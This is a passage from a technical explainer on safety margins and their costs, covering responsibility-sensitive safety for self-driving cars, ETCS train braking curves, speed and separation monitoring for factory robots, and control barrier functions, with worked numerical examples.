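*Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (Hassanin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested RSS on 6,146 car-following episodes recorded on Shanghai freeways, 223 of them near crashes. The study built RSS into two automatic controllers and compared them with the human drivers. RSS made at least 80 percent of the near crashes less severe. In most of the near crashes, a modified version of RSS raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other.

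These gains probably overstate what RSS contributes. In the near crashes, a human had driven badly or reacted late, so almost any attentive controller would have done better. Comparing the same controllers with and without RSS would separate its effect from that of replacing the human driver.

Hassanin and colleagues modified RSS because they found it too conservative. The original assumes that the following car accelerates as hard as it can during the response time. They used the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier instead, and added a small gap for cars at a standstill. Cars with the modified version drove faster on average and left smaller gaps. In the example at 20 m/s, the gap would be 5.4 m shorter for a car that isn't accelerating. Intel considered a similar change for its library but decided against it, partly because a car can speed up unintentionally, for instance downhill.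 The two groups aren't independent, since Hassanin and colleagues include a researcher from Intel, then Mobileye's parent company.

Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every car is 4.5 m long and keeps exactly the minimum distance at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 m and about 2,700 with gaps of 22.0 m. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) describes an earlier controller by the same team that always assumed worst-case braking ahead. In simulations, it significantly reduced road capacity until most cars were automated and connected by radio. The team then replaced the worst-case assumption with a limit on the probability of getting too close, which improved capacity but gave up the absolute guarantee.

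### Too cautious to drive, or too permissive to guarantee

The main criticism of RSS is that no single set of values is both safe and practical. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the minimum distance for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under different assumptions about their brakes and the road. Some of their results are:

| Leader's hardest braking | Follower brakes at 0.05–0.1 g, as on ice | Follower brakes at 0.3–0.4 g | Follower brakes at 0.6–1.0 g |
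|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621 m | 26 m | 2 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| 1 g or more | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

A car that always allowed for ice would leave a gap of more than 600 m on a dry summer road. In dense traffic even 40 m is a problem, because other drivers move into the gap and the car has to drop back again. If the designer instead chooses values for a dry road, the guarantee fails when the car behind drives over a patch of ice that the tyres of the car in front missed.

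The critics also found that the formula compares only the places where the cars stop, which is correct if the leader brakes harder than the follower. Suppose instead that the follower guarantees braking of at least 8 m/s² and the leader can manage only 4, with the other values as before. The formula then gives a minimum distance of zero, but the follower would come 1.9 m closer to the leader before matching its speed. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for such cases.

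For the larger problem, they propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, each with its own assumptions. The car would use short distances on flat, dry roads and switch to longer ones as it approached a bridge in near-freezing weather, before its sensors detected any ice. The proof then holds within each set, but there is still some chance that the car has picked the wrong set.

The 2017 RSS paper anticipated much of this criticism. It concedes that assuming a very high braking value for the leader amounts to treating every car ahead as if it stood still, which makes normal traffic impossible. It argues that human drivers also rely on reasonable assumptions, that regulators should set the values, and that the values can differ for wet, icy or snowy roads. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) likewise treats the values as a balance between safety and usefulness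 that can vary between cultures.

This reply is better at establishing who is responsible than whether cars will collide. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s² and doubts that a rule could limit them to less. If the lead car in the first example braked that hard, the 40.4 m gap would be too short for a follower braking at 4 m/s², which would hit it at about 29 km/h. But the follower would need only 4.7 m/s² to stop in time, and most cars on a dry road can brake much harder than that. A broken assumption therefore causes a crash only if the follower cannot brake hard enough to compensate, which is most likely on ice.

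Some users choose braking values to match customary following distances. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) set the follower's braking at 6 m/s² to roughly match a German rule of thumb, under which the distance in metres is half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the rule gives 50 m, and the paper's values give about 48 m. Intel's suggested starting values are more cautious, requiring about 41 m at 50 km/h, where the rule gives 25 m.

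### Margins in deployed cars in 2025 and 2026

Several companies with self-driving vehicles on public roads help write the IEEE standard. According to IEEE (2026), the working group's voting members include the robotaxi operators Waymo and Zoox, the self-driving truck company Aurora, and NVIDIA. In May 2026 the group published an amendment, 2846a, which extends the standard to more situations and kinds of road user. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes how to find and check values for the standard's assumptions.

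An outsider can't tell from a company's membership what response time or braking it assumes for its cars. Two companies could both follow the standard while one kept a following distance of 22 m and the other 40 m at the same speed. To compare their margins, an outsider would need each company's assumed response time and braking values and the road conditions in which it uses them.

Researchers also use RSS to test self-driving software. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative and replaces them with shorter ones based on what is physically possible. It uses the shorter distances to generate situations in which a car could still avoid a collision but its software fails to do so.

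## Trains: speed curves that tighten towards a stopping point

On European main lines with the European Train Control System (ETCS), the limit is a point the train must not pass, such as the end of the track section reserved for it. Slack is the distance left before the train has to start braking from its current speed. While developers of self-driving cars mostly choose for themselves how hard they assume a car can brake, under ETCS the company that runs the track specifies how sure it wants to be that a train's emergency brakes are strong enough. The train's computer uses that confidence level to calculate its thresholds.

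Steel wheels grip steel rails weakly, so a high-speed train needs several kilometres to stop. On a conventional line, drivers start braking at a fixed signal, so trains with weaker brakes have to run more slowly to stop in the distance available. *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020), a guide from the European Union Agency for Railways, explains that under the European Train Control System (ETCS), all trains may run at the line speed, but those with weaker brakes have to start braking earlier. The driver follows a display in the cab instead of signals beside the track.

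### Five thresholds

ERA (2024), the handbook for the agency's braking-curve calculator, shows an example of a train approaching a stopping point at 160 km/h. The colours and sounds in this table come from ERA's *ETCS control elements (CNT)*, part of a handbook for drivers:

| Threshold | Distance before the stopping point | What the driver sees and hears | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
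| Indication | 1,745 m | Yellow speed gauge, one short sound | Shows that it is time to brake |
| Permitted speed | 1,364 m | Orange gauge, a different sound, once | Alerts the driver to the excess speed |
| Warning | 1,275 m | Orange gauge, continuous sound | Warns that it is about to brake |
| Service-brake intervention | 1,186 m | Red gauge | Applies the ordinary brakes fully |
| Emergency-brake intervention | 1,098 m | Red gauge | Applies the emergency brakes |

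At 160 km/h the driver has almost nine seconds between the first two thresholds and two seconds between each later pair. The computer recalculates all five thresholds several times a second, and they move closer to the stopping point as the train slows. A driver who brakes promptly and firmly enough therefore never reaches the later ones.

The service-brake stage is optional and exists because frequent emergency braking can damage trains and track. DB Netz (2022), which then ran most of Germany's rail network, lists settings that do not allow this stage when a train is braking towards a target, so the emergency brakes are the first to intervene.

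The German settings also differ in when an intervention ends. On lines where ETCS supervises the train fully, the emergency brakes release as soon as the reason for braking is gone. On lines with a limited version of ETCS, they stay on until the train has stopped, so they can't repeatedly switch on and off.

### Working backwards from the stopping point

The computer starts at the stopping point, where the speed must be zero, and works backwards along the track. It divides the route into pieces on which the slope and the braking rate are constant. On each piece,

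distance = (higher speed² − lower speed²) ÷ (2 × braking)

Joining the pieces gives the emergency braking curve, which shows, for each place, the highest speed from which the emergency brakes can still stop the train. The braking rate in the formula is the guaranteed rate, adjusted for the slope.

The curve assumes that the brakes are already at full strength and that the train's speed and position are known exactly. The computer therefore adds distance for the time the brakes take to build up and for errors in both measurements, then adds time for the driver to react.

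Suppose a train travels at 40 m/s (144 km/h) down a slope of 1 in 100, which reduces its braking by about 0.1 m/s². It has no service-brake stage. Its emergency brakes nominally slow it by 1.2 m/s² and take the equivalent of 3.5 seconds to build up. A factor of 0.75 allows for weak or failed brakes, and a factor of 0.9 allows for wet rails. The measured speed may be 3 percent too low. The train corrects its position whenever it passes a balise, a transmitter between the rails. The permitted position error is 5 m plus 5 percent of the distance travelled since the last balise, so it may be 55 m if that balise is 1,000 m behind.

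| Step | Adds | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal braking on dry, level track | 667 m | 667 m |
| Weak or failed brakes (factor 0.75) | 222 m | 889 m |
| Wet rails (factor 0.9) | 99 m | 988 m |
| Downhill slope | 139 m | 1,127 m |
| Speed error | 69 m | 1,195 m |
| Brake build-up | 144 m | 1,340 m |
| Position error | 55 m | 1,395 m: emergency brakes |
| Driver, 4 seconds | 160 m | 1,555 m: permitted speed |
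| Driver, another 9 seconds | 360 m | 1,915 m: indication |

The indication appears at almost three times the nominal braking distance from the stopping point. The train covers more than a quarter of the total distance during the time allowed for the driver. The driver has the same four and nine seconds in ERA's examples for passenger trains without a service-brake stage.

ERA's high-speed example has similar proportions. At 300 km/h on the same slope, the indication comes 7.5 km before the stopping point, although nominal braking on dry, level track would take only about 3.2 km. Freight trains need long distances even at low speed because their brakes build up slowly. In another example, the indication for a freight train at 100 km/h comes 2,189 m before the stopping point, slightly farther out than for a passenger train at 160 km/h.

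### Choosing the margin by probability

Two trains of the same type do not brake equally hard, because brake pads vary and components fail. ETCS turns this variation into a correction factor for dry rails. The track company chooses a confidence level, which is the probability that a single emergency braking on dry rails will reach at least the strength used in the computer's calculations. ERA's calculator offers ten levels, starting with 50, 90 and 99 percent and ending with the default, 99.9999999 percent, which allows one emergency braking in a billion to fall short of that strength.

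The train's operator has to find the factor for each level. CEN's *Definition of ETCS brake curve parameters for Gamma trains* (2025), a European standard, describes how to do this with a Monte Carlo simulation. The engineer models the train's brake system, including how often each part fails and how much its performance varies. A computer draws a random condition for every part, calculates the train's total braking and repeats this many times. At the 99.9 percent level, the factor is the value that 999 in every 1,000 simulated trains reach.

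Suppose the braking of the train in the example varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percent. From 40 m/s on dry, level track, the levels give these distances:

| Confidence level | Too weak | Correction factor | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 time in 2 | 1.00 | 667 m |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 0.95 | 703 m |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.88 | 761 m |
| 99.99999% | 1 in 10 million | 0.79 | 842 m |
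| 99.9999999% | 1 in a billion | 0.76 | 877 m |

If braking strength follows a bell curve, making weak braking a hundred times rarer takes only 35 m more at the bottom of the table. Allowing for failed parts can take much more, especially on short trains. Suppose each brake fails independently once in 10,000 uses, and the track company accepts one weak braking in a million. A train with six brakes then has to allow for one failure and loses 17 percent of its braking, while a train with 60 brakes has to allow for two failures but loses only 3 percent. This may be why ERA's three-coach train has a factor of little more than 0.7, while the high-speed train has about 0.8 at a stricter confidence level.

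Nobody can test a billion emergency stops, so the highest levels depend on the model of the brakes. If the model leaves out a fault that affects many brakes at once, the true probability of weak braking may be much higher than calculated. However, weak braking does not always carry a train past its stopping point, because the speed and position errors are rarely at their worst at the same time.

ERA also warns against confusing this probability with the reliability of the ETCS equipment. The equipment must not fail to command the brakes more than once in a billion hours, whereas the confidence level concerns what the brakes do after the command.

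A railway can choose a level by starting from the accident rate it is willing to accept. Meyer, Chavagnat and Bourgeteau (2011), in *Computation of the safe emergency braking deceleration for trains operated by ETCS/ERTMS*, describe an approach from the French railway SNCF that begins by dividing up a safety target. Suppose a train somewhere on a network needs the full guaranteed braking to stop in time 1,000 times a year. The brakes would be too weak 100 times a year at the 90 percent level, but only once in 10,000 years at one failure in ten million.

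In Germany, DB Netz sets the confidence level to 99.99999 percent on lines with full ETCS supervision and to 90 percent on lines with the limited version, where drivers still follow signals beside the track and ETCS is a backup.

### A separate allowance for wet rails

The confidence level covers only dry rails, because engineers find braking on wet rails extremely difficult to model statistically. For wet rails, ETCS uses a second factor, which comes from field tests of the system that stops the wheels from sliding. The track company decides how much of this reduction to apply:

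guaranteed braking = nominal braking × dry factor × (wet factor + w × (1 − wet factor))

The full reduction applies at the default, w = 0, and disappears at w = 1, where the bracket equals 1. In the example, the guaranteed braking before the slope is 0.81 m/s² with w = 0 and 0.90 m/s² with w = 1.

A confidence level alone does not show how cautious a railway is. Germany, for example, sets w to 1 and allows trains to leave out the correction for speed error. With both changes and the same dry factor of 0.75, the emergency brakes of the train in the example would intervene at 1,195 m instead of 1,395 m. The stated confidence would still be 99.99999 percent, because it does not cover wet rails or the speed measurement.

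### What the margins cost

Ideally, a train receives permission to continue before it reaches the indication. If the permission comes after that, the driver starts braking for a section of track that may clear a few seconds later. The distance of the indication from the stopping point is therefore a major part of the headway, the shortest gap at which trains can follow each other without disturbance.

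Suppose trains like the one in the example are 200 m long, the track is divided into sections of 1,000 m, and the equipment needs five seconds to pass on a new permission. The gap between the fronts of successive trains is then 1,915 + 1,000 + 200 + 200 = 3,315 m, or 83 seconds, which allows 43 trains an hour. With the German settings for wet rails and speed error, the gap is 78 seconds, allowing 46 trains an hour. Stations and mixed traffic reduce both hourly figures on a real line.

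Poor information about a train's brakes also reduces capacity. Locomotives pull different wagons from day to day, so nobody can simulate every combination in advance. The driver enters one number for the braking power of the whole train, and a standard formula converts it into a braking curve. ERA compared this method with one that uses detailed brake data, for the same three-coach train at 160 km/h. The indication came at 2,107 m with the detailed data and at 2,464 m with the single number, which is eight seconds earlier. The simpler method also has no stated confidence level. The track company chooses the method's correction factors, and the resulting reliability can differ between types of train.

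Saoulidis (2025), in a thesis from Delft, notes that little is known about how drivers brake with ETCS in practice, because only about 10 percent of the Dutch network uses it. The thesis cites research finding that drivers deviate from the recommended speed curve, which wastes track capacity.

The curves make smooth braking difficult. Suppose the driver in the example starts braking at the indication and slows evenly at 0.42 m/s², just enough to stop at the right place. If the position error stays at 55 m, the train exceeds the permitted speed at about 80 km/h, with 600 m to go. If the driver keeps braking at the same rate, the emergency brakes intervene at about 57 km/h, with 300 m to go. As in the wall example, the calculation doesn't account for braking already under way. To avoid this unnecessary intervention, the driver has to brake harder at first and then approach slowly.

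The position error would also make the permitted speed fall to zero 55 m before the stopping point. ETCS therefore stops lowering the permitted speed at a level called the release speed, so that the train can creep up to the stopping point. If the train goes past it, the emergency brakes come on. Germany's usual release speed is 40 km/h. The train in the example would need about 125 m to stop from that speed, so there has to be free track beyond the stopping point.

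### Proposals to recover capacity

Marek, Myslivec and Drápal (2020), in *Modell der ETCS-Bremskurven*, proposed new formulas that account for braking already under way. They believe the current calculation is very harmful to railway operations and possibly to capacity.

In the example, at 20 m/s, the calculation allows 352 m for build-up and emergency braking, leaving aside measurement errors. If the train is already slowing at 0.7 m/s² and keeps that braking while the emergency brakes build up, it needs only 283 m. Counting this braking would shorten the allowance by 69 m without assuming stronger brakes or accepting a higher risk. This relies on measuring the train's deceleration correctly and on the braking continuing when the emergency brakes take over.

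A formal change request, CR1385, follows the same idea. Marek (2024), in *ETCS Braking curves*, summarises its principle: remove the supervision limits when the train is braking enough. The 2023 European specifications already included some changes to bring the curves closer to real train behaviour, according to Marek and Bartholomeus (2024) in *How can ETCS braking curves be adapted to a more realistic behaviour*. Engineers have requested further changes, partly to reduce the need for a release speed.

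Automatic train operation (ATO) could recover some of the time allowed for the driver to react. ATO controls the motors and brakes to keep to the timetable, but it cannot command the emergency brakes, and ETCS continues to enforce the limits. In the example, a computer that needed no advance warning could start braking at the permitted-speed threshold, nine seconds later than a driver who responds at once to the indication. It could also follow the curve's awkward shape more exactly than a person can.

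The *Catalogue of Symbols* (2025) from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, keeps the existing stages of indication, excess speed and warning. During automatic driving, however, the speed gauge stays white or grey where it would otherwise turn yellow or orange, so the colours do not prompt someone who is not driving. Changing the colours does not shorten the headway. To gain the nine seconds, railways would also have to let permission to continue reach automatic trains later, which would leave a driver who had to take over at that moment less time to brake.

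## Industrial robots: slowing and stopping as people come near

A person can walk towards a factory robot while it is braking, whereas a train's stopping point is fixed. Factories have traditionally used fences to keep people away from robots. Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors instead. The robot slows when a person enters an outer zone and stops when the person enters an inner one. The limit is contact between a person and a moving part of the robot, and slack is the distance between them.

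*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes the usual arrangement of zones. The robot runs at full speed while people are in a green area, slows down when someone is in a yellow one, and stops when someone enters a red one. The sensors typically do not measure how fast the person is moving. Designers can add hysteresis so that the robot does not keep switching between speeds when someone stands at the edge of an area.

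Another method, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch people but limits its speed so that contact does not injure them. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, expect speed and separation monitoring to remain the better choice for many faster tasks.

### The protective distance

In 2016 ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, ISO/TS 15066. It defines a protective separation distance, the closest that a person and a hazardous moving part of the robot may come to each other. The formula adds up everything that can use up the gap before the robot has stopped:

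protective distance = v × (R + T) + u × R + B + C + Z

- v × (R + T) is the person's movement. The person walks at speed v during the robot's reaction time R and its stopping time T.
- u × R is the robot's movement towards the person, at speed u, before it reacts.
- B is the robot's stopping distance.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or arm can reach past the edge of the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
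- Z is the error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the sensors do not measure the person's speed, the designer has to assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021).

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
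|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before it reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Total before the last two terms | | 0.89 m |

The last two terms depend on the sensors. For a cell in a motor factory, *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) allows 0.21 m for intrusion and about 0.05 m for measurement errors. With those values, the distance in the example is 1.15 m.

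The result is accurate only if the stopping figures are. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e, a common robot arm, before adding the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. It assumes that the arm moves at 5 m/s and stops in 0.1 s over a distance of 5 cm. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 25 cm, which would raise the total to about 0.44 m. The calculation also assumes a reaction time of only 4 milliseconds, two cycles of the robot's controller, which leaves almost no time for a sensor to detect the person.

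### How much slowing down helps

In the example, the person's movement accounts for almost three quarters of the 0.89 m. Halving the robot's speed therefore does little unless the robot also stops sooner:

| Robot's speed | Stopping time | Person's movement | Robot's movement | Total before the last two terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.64 m | 0.13 m | 0.77 m |
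| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.49 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.31 m |

Halving the robot's speed shortens the distance by only 14 percent if its stopping time stays the same. If the robot brakes equally hard at both speeds, its stopping time also halves and the distance shrinks by 45 percent, mostly because the person has less time to walk. The reduction may be smaller for a real robot, because part of its stopping time, such as the time its brakes take to engage, does not depend on its speed.

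The outer zone slows the robot early so that it can keep working as the person comes closer. A robot that stays at 1 m/s has to stop when the person is 0.89 m away, while one that has already slowed to 0.5 m/s can keep working until the person is 0.49 m away. Reacting and slowing from 1 to 0.5 m/s takes 0.25 s, during which the person and the robot together close the gap by 0.61 m. The outer zone therefore has to begin at 1.10 m, again before adding the last two terms.

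The robot can also slow continuously. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) turns the protective distance into a speed limit that depends on how far away the person is. If the robot always brakes at a rate b and the current distance is S, solving the formula for the robot's speed gives

highest speed = √(v² + (b × R)² + 2 × b × (S − C − Z)) − b × R − v

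In the example, b is 3.3 m/s². With the last two terms subtracted from the distance, the robot may move at 1 m/s when the person is 0.89 m away, 0.65 m/s at 0.6 m and 0.23 m/s at 0.3 m. It must have stopped by 0.16 m, the distance the person walks during the reaction time.

### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2011 edition listed speed and separation monitoring as one of four ways for people and robots to work together, but gave no details. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 supplement, added them. The second part of the latest edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), incorporates most of that supplement.

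Hartmann and colleagues compared the documents and found that the protective-distance formulas are now in Annex L, which is binding. The force and pressure limits for different parts of the body, used in power and force limiting, are in an annex that is only informative, although the main text refers to it. Another binding annex sets minimum reliability levels for safety functions. The instruction handbook must state the robot's stopping distances and the number of people the system is designed for.

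The new edition does not use the term "collaborative robot", because a robot by itself can't be shown to be safe around people. The same arm may be harmless carrying a cardboard box and dangerous holding a blade, so the assessment has to cover the tool, the workpiece and the task.

### A robot cell without fences

Kim and colleagues tested a two-armed robot on a motor production line in Pohang, South Korea, run by their employer, the robot maker Neuromeka. One arm picked up motors and inserted cables, and the other carried a soldering iron. Neural networks trained on human demonstrations controlled the delicate movements, and ordinary programs controlled the rest. The robot completed 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, with no fence between it and the workers who brought parts and collected finished motors.

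A laser scanner monitored the area. Ten times a second, another neural network estimated which parts of the space around the robot contained a person or other obstacle. The inner zone covered the robot's working area, and the robot stopped if obstacles filled more than 0.1 percent of it. A slow-down zone extended 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, and an obstacle there slowed the robot to 70 percent of its normal speed. A light on the table was green for normal operation, yellow for slow and red for stopped.

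Someone walking straight in at 1.6 m/s would cross the slow-down zone in 0.2 to 0.4 s, or two to four updates of the network, so the zone is more useful when people stand or work beside the table than when they walk quickly towards it.

To measure the cost in production time, the team recorded the scanner data and robot motions for 10 motors with workers present. They then replayed the recordings on a computer with different safety rules:

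| Safety rule | Increase in production time over no intervention |
|---|---|
| Fixed slow-down and stop zones, with learned detection | 9% |
| Stop zone that moves with the arms, with learned detection | 11% |
| Stop for anything the scanner detects within 0.2 m of the table | 23% |

The long run supports the first figure. It averaged 172 s per motor including slowdowns and safety stops, about 8 percent more than the 159 s the robot needed without them. The 23 percent is harder to interpret because that rule had no slow-down stage and also used a different boundary and a simpler detection method, so the comparison does not show how much time the slow-down stage saved.

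Even without interruptions, the robot was slower than experienced workers, who took 141 s. The factory gained because the worker who used to solder could run another machine and test finished motors at the same time. Kim and colleagues estimate that this would raise output by 81 to 99 percent at that stage and by about 5 percent across the whole production process.

### How safe was 70 percent speed?

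A person in the slow-down zone could be closer to a moving arm than the protective distance allows, so the design relied on contact at the reduced speed being gentle enough. The team calculated a maximum impact energy of 0.295 joules. This was below the limits it used for the hand (0.49 J), the forearm (1.30 J) and the chest (1.60 J), but 2.7 times the limit for the face (0.11 J).

Impact energy increases with the square of speed, so the speed would have to fall to 70 × √(0.11 ÷ 0.295), or about 43 percent, to meet the limit for the face. The team kept 70 percent because the arms worked between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, where they were unlikely to hit a standing person's head. The head of a worker bending over the table could still be at that height. The energy limits are for blunt contact with someone who is free to move away, and they do not cover burns from a soldering iron.

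The network learned to recognise obstacles mostly from simulated moving boxes. Its real training data, less than eight minutes of scans, contained no people and taught it only to ignore the robot's own cables and parts. The safety analysis covers lost production and impact energy but not how often the network would miss a person. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype and say certification would require more rigorous validation.

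### Zones that move with the robot

A fixed zone has to cover every place the arm might reach. If an arm can reach 1 m from its base in any direction and the protective distance is 1.15 m, the robot has to stop whenever someone comes within 2.15 m of its base. It has to stop even when the arm is fully extended away from that person and its tip is more than 3 m from them. A zone that follows the arm avoids such stops.

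The zone can also depend on direction, because the formula counts only the robot's speed towards the person. If the arm in the worked example moves sideways past the person, the two robot terms drop out and the distance falls from 0.89 to 0.64 m. Measuring the person's speed can shorten the distance further. For someone standing still, the formula gives only 0.25 m, but that person may suddenly step forward, so a designer has to allow for that movement.

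ISO/TS 15066 already allowed the protective distance to vary. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* recalculates it whenever the person or robot moves, aiming to keep it short so that the robot does not slow down unnecessarily. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* instead adapts the robot's speed to where people's body parts are, whereas the usual practice is to set one constant speed for the worst collision possible at the workplace. In the motor factory, adapting the speed could allow 70 percent speed near a hand and 43 percent near a face, as long as the sensors could reliably tell the two apart.

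In the Neuromeka replay, the moving zone consisted of spheres around the parts of each arm. With the published settings, a sphere's radius is 0.49 m when that part is still and 0.59 m when it moves at 1 m/s. Speed therefore has little effect on the zone's size, and any advantage over a fixed stop zone comes mainly from following the arm. The settings also include a stopping time of 0.01 s, which would require the arm to slow from 1 m/s at about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. With the 0.3 s stopping time from the worked example, the radius at 1 m/s would be 1.31 m. The robot would then stop more often, so the 11 percent loss is probably an underestimate.

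Moving zones may be most useful when the robot has to change position. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* discusses a robot that fastens collars on an aircraft fuselage, where people may be better at reaching some places and robots at reaching others. It covers a fenced robot, a robot with fixed sensors, and an autonomous robot with a fully dynamic safety zone. A fixed zone around the whole fuselage would keep people away from places where the robot is not working.

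### When fixed zones do better

*Dynamic and probabilistic safety zones for autonomous mobile robots operating near humans* (Saffre, Hildmann and colleagues, 2024) compares fixed and moving zones in a simulation. The simulated robots were mobile ones, such as self-driving forklifts, so the numbers don't apply directly to robot arms.

The robots crossed a 32-by-32-cell grid, and pedestrians walked across their path in a corridor 16 cells wide. With the fixed zone, robots moved at half speed anywhere in the corridor, even when it was empty. With moving zones, they travelled at full speed but could not enter the 3-by-3-cell square around each pedestrian. At first, the simulation gave the robots everyone's exact position at all times.

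In an empty corridor, a robot needs about 62 time steps per trip with the fixed zone and 42 without it, so moving zones allow about 50% more trips. This advantage shrank as the number of pedestrians grew, because the robots had to wait for them or go around them. The two methods performed equally well at about 25 pedestrians, and the fixed zone was better with more. When the personal zones measured 5 by 5 cells, the two methods were equal at about 9 pedestrians. In both cases, the personal zones would cover about 225 of the corridor's 512 cells if they did not overlap.

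The comparison measures completed trips, but the two rules do not protect people equally. A robot in the fixed zone could pass right beside a pedestrian at half speed, while the moving zones normally kept at least one empty cell between robot and pedestrian. A fixed zone that required the same separation would have allowed fewer trips.

### Zones based on probability

Saffre and colleagues then let some of the position updates fail. When the system lost track of a pedestrian, it calculated where that person might have gone and extended the zone around those places. The zone grew with each missed update and shrank again when a new position arrived.

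Robots that must avoid every place a person could be stay safe but may soon have nowhere to go. The researchers therefore tried letting the robots ignore places where the probability of finding the person was below 10, 1 or 0.1 percent. With a lower cut-off, the robots entered someone's safety zone by mistake less often but completed fewer trips.

When 90 percent of updates failed, mistakes became more common as the number of pedestrians rose, then less common in dense crowds, where the zones overlapped and a robot avoiding one person often also kept away from another it had lost track of.

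The study does not currently recommend probabilistic zones, because they do not protect people as well as zones based on known positions. It also concludes that confidence in a measurement matters more than precision. A robot can work safely if there is a 99.9999 percent chance that a person is at least 8 m away, even if the person's exact position is unknown. A 90 percent chance that the person is at a precise spot 15 m away is not enough, because the person might be right beside the robot.

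### Certification and predictability

A fixed zone is easy to inspect because a tester can mark its edge on the floor, move a dummy across it and check that the robot stops in time. The edge of a moving zone changes with the arm's position, speed and direction, and perhaps with the person's speed, so the tester has far more cases to check. A technical report on how to validate these distances is still under development, according to *RIA TR R15.1006-202X*, an entry in StandICT.eu's standards database.

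COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), a test procedure from a European robot-safety project, measures the distance left between the robot and an object after the robot has fully stopped. The tester therefore does not need to know where the zone's edge was at each moment, and the same test works for fixed and moving zones. The tester can concentrate on the hardest cases, such as the highest speed, the heaviest load and the arm at full reach.

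This reply works best for zones that depend only on the robot's own position and speed, which its joint sensors measure directly. A zone that depends on a neural network to detect people is harder to certify. If the network doesn't recognise someone in an unusual posture, the robot may not stop, and testing the arm's brakes will not reveal the problem. For zones based on probability, someone must also decide what chance of getting too close is acceptable.

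Workers also find a painted line easier to learn than an invisible boundary that moves. With a moving boundary, they may stop the robot by accident or stand somewhere that was safe a moment ago. A coloured light like the one in the motor factory helps, although it shows only what the robot is doing now, not where the boundary is. The factory could also paint a line around the largest area the moving zone can cover. Anyone outside the line would know they were clear of the robot and wouldn't slow it down, and the zone could still shrink inside the line to let people work closer.

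## Control algorithms that limit how fast a system may approach a boundary

A factory robot can slow down continuously as a person comes closer, instead of changing speed at the edge of a zone. Control barrier functions apply the same principle to other machines and limits. They restrict how fast a system may approach its limit, and the restriction tightens as the system gets closer. Engineers usually place them in a filter between a machine's main controller and its motors or brakes.

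### A speed limit that falls with the slack

Let h be the slack, which is positive on the safe side of the limit and zero at the limit itself. The usual rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The rule does not limit how fast h can grow, but it never lets h fall faster than γ × h, where γ (gamma) is a number the designer chooses.

When a vehicle drives straight at a wall, h is the distance to the wall and it falls at the vehicle's speed. The rule then says that the speed may not exceed γ × distance. With γ = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

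| Distance to the wall | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m/s |
| 10 m | 5 m/s |
| 5 m | 2.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s |

A vehicle that obeys this rule never reaches the wall. In a tenth of a second it can use up at most about 5 percent of the distance it has left. Starting from 20 m, it can get to about 19 m, then 18.05 m, then 17.15 m. Each step takes a share of what remains, so no number of steps brings the distance to zero. In continuous time, the slack after t seconds satisfies

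h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−γt)

The right-hand side halves every 1.4 seconds when γ = 0.5, but it always stays positive.

For the wall, the rule is the same as a minimum time to collision of 1 ÷ γ, or two seconds here. A collision warning triggers at such a value, whereas a barrier function holds the vehicle at that value all the way to the wall.

### The smallest change to the planned action

The filter leaves a planned command unchanged if it obeys the rule. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest permitted command, usually the one with the smallest squared difference from the original.

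For a vehicle heading straight at the wall, the filter's output is the lower of the planned speed and γ × distance. If the vehicle approaches at an angle, the filter limits only its speed towards the wall. For example, suppose the vehicle is 5 m from the wall and its planned velocity is 8 m/s towards the wall and 6 m/s along it. With γ = 0.5, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 2.5 m/s and leaves the speed along it at 6 m/s. Stopping would also obey the rule, but it would change the plan more than necessary.

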